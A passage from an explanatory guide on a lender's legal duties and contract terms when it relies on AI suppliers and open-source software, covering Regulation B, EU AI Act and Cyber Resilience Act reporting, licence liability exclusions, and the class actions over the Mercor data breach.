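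The lender's own investigation may also become evidence against it. Regulation B protects the results of some voluntary tests, but only if the test produces new information and the lender corrects the problems it finds. A test using pairs of invented applications could qualify, but rescoring real applications probably would not, because it relies on the lender's existing files. The lender still has to rescore them, since there may be no other way to find the victims, and it should involve a lawyer from the start.

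From December 2027, the AI Act will add a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a credit-scoring system could qualify.

### Terms to ask a supplier for

A contract cannot transfer the lender's duties to its applicants, but it can get the lender the information it needs to fulfil them.

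| Subject | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours of a suspected compromise, even before the supplier has confirmed it | The lender's own deadlines are short |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, and access to the old version for comparison | A changed model needs a new review |
| Logs | The time and model version of each request, kept for five years without the applicant's text | Applicants may sue years later |
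| Audits | The investigation report after an incident, as well as the annual certificate | A certificate describes procedures, not the incident |
| Subcontractors | A current list, a right to object, and the same duties for each of them | The attack may begin with a supplier's supplier |
| Liability | A separate, higher limit for data theft and altered outputs | The usual limit is often a year's fees |
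| Exit | Return and deletion of data, and six months of continued service | The lender may have to leave in the middle of an investigation |

The liability limit often determines whether a claim is worth making. If the letter service costs $60,000 a year and its contract limits liability to one year's fees, the lender can recover at most $60,000. Writing to 1.1 million people at a dollar each would cost $1.1 million. A higher limit helps only if the supplier can pay, so the lender should ask a small supplier for proof of insurance.

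Exclusions matter as much as the liability limit. Many contracts exclude "indirect" losses, and a supplier could argue that these include compensation paid to refused applicants. The contract should therefore list the costs the lender wants covered, such as letters to customers, investigation, rescoring and compensation.

A large model provider is unlikely to rewrite its standard terms for a lender that sends it 1,000 letters a day. The lender can look for a provider with better standard terms, or send less data. The contract matters less if the letter service receives only placeholders instead of customers' details.

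### What open-source licences leave out

LiteLLM publishes most of its gateway under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for damages. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses the Apache licence, which has similar exclusions except where the law overrides them, for instance after deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Neither licence entitles users to incident notices, logs, audits or help with moving to another product.

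The reasons are practical. Anyone can download the software anonymously, so its developers do not know whom to warn. They are also not paid for taking on a risk that grows with every new user. A volunteer who faced claims from thousands of companies would probably stop publishing.

A company can buy some of the missing contract terms from a developer that sells a paid edition or from a firm that supports other people's software. It should check that the contract covers the package it installs, because a promise about a supplier's hosted service may not extend to the free library.

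The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of commercial software to report severe security incidents to the authorities within 24 hours and to inform affected users. These duties were due to start on 11 September 2026. They apply to free software only if the publisher supplies it as part of a business.

New EU product liability rules apply to software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, and injured people can claim compensation from its maker without proving fault. The rules do not cover discrimination, loss of privacy or purely financial loss on their own, so they would not help in either of the lender's two cases.

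### The Mercor lawsuits

Lawsuits over the Mercor breach could test whether people can claim directly from a supplier's supplier. According to HR Dive, contractors who train AI models through Mercor filed at least four class actions in a federal court in California in April 2026. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists negligence, breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment among the claims. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* later reported at least seven class actions.

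At least one of the early suits names Mercor alone, according to Compliance Hub's *Five Lawsuits Mercor Data Breach Litigation Breakdown*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes another, a proposed class action by five job applicants and workers against Mercor and two companies further up the supply chain, LiteLLM and the compliance firm Delve. The plaintiffs allege that all three negligently failed to protect their personal information. They also rely on an Illinois law about employers who use AI to analyse video interviews.

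These are allegations. The reports describe the filing of the suits and mention no judgment or settlement.

The workers never accepted LiteLLM's licence, so its exclusion of liability may not bind them. They would still have to persuade a court that a software publisher owes a duty of care to strangers whose data its users hold. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. The claim against Delve raises a similar question about compliance firms, which have usually never dealt with their clients' customers. A win against either company would help the lender's applicants sue that company as well as the lender.
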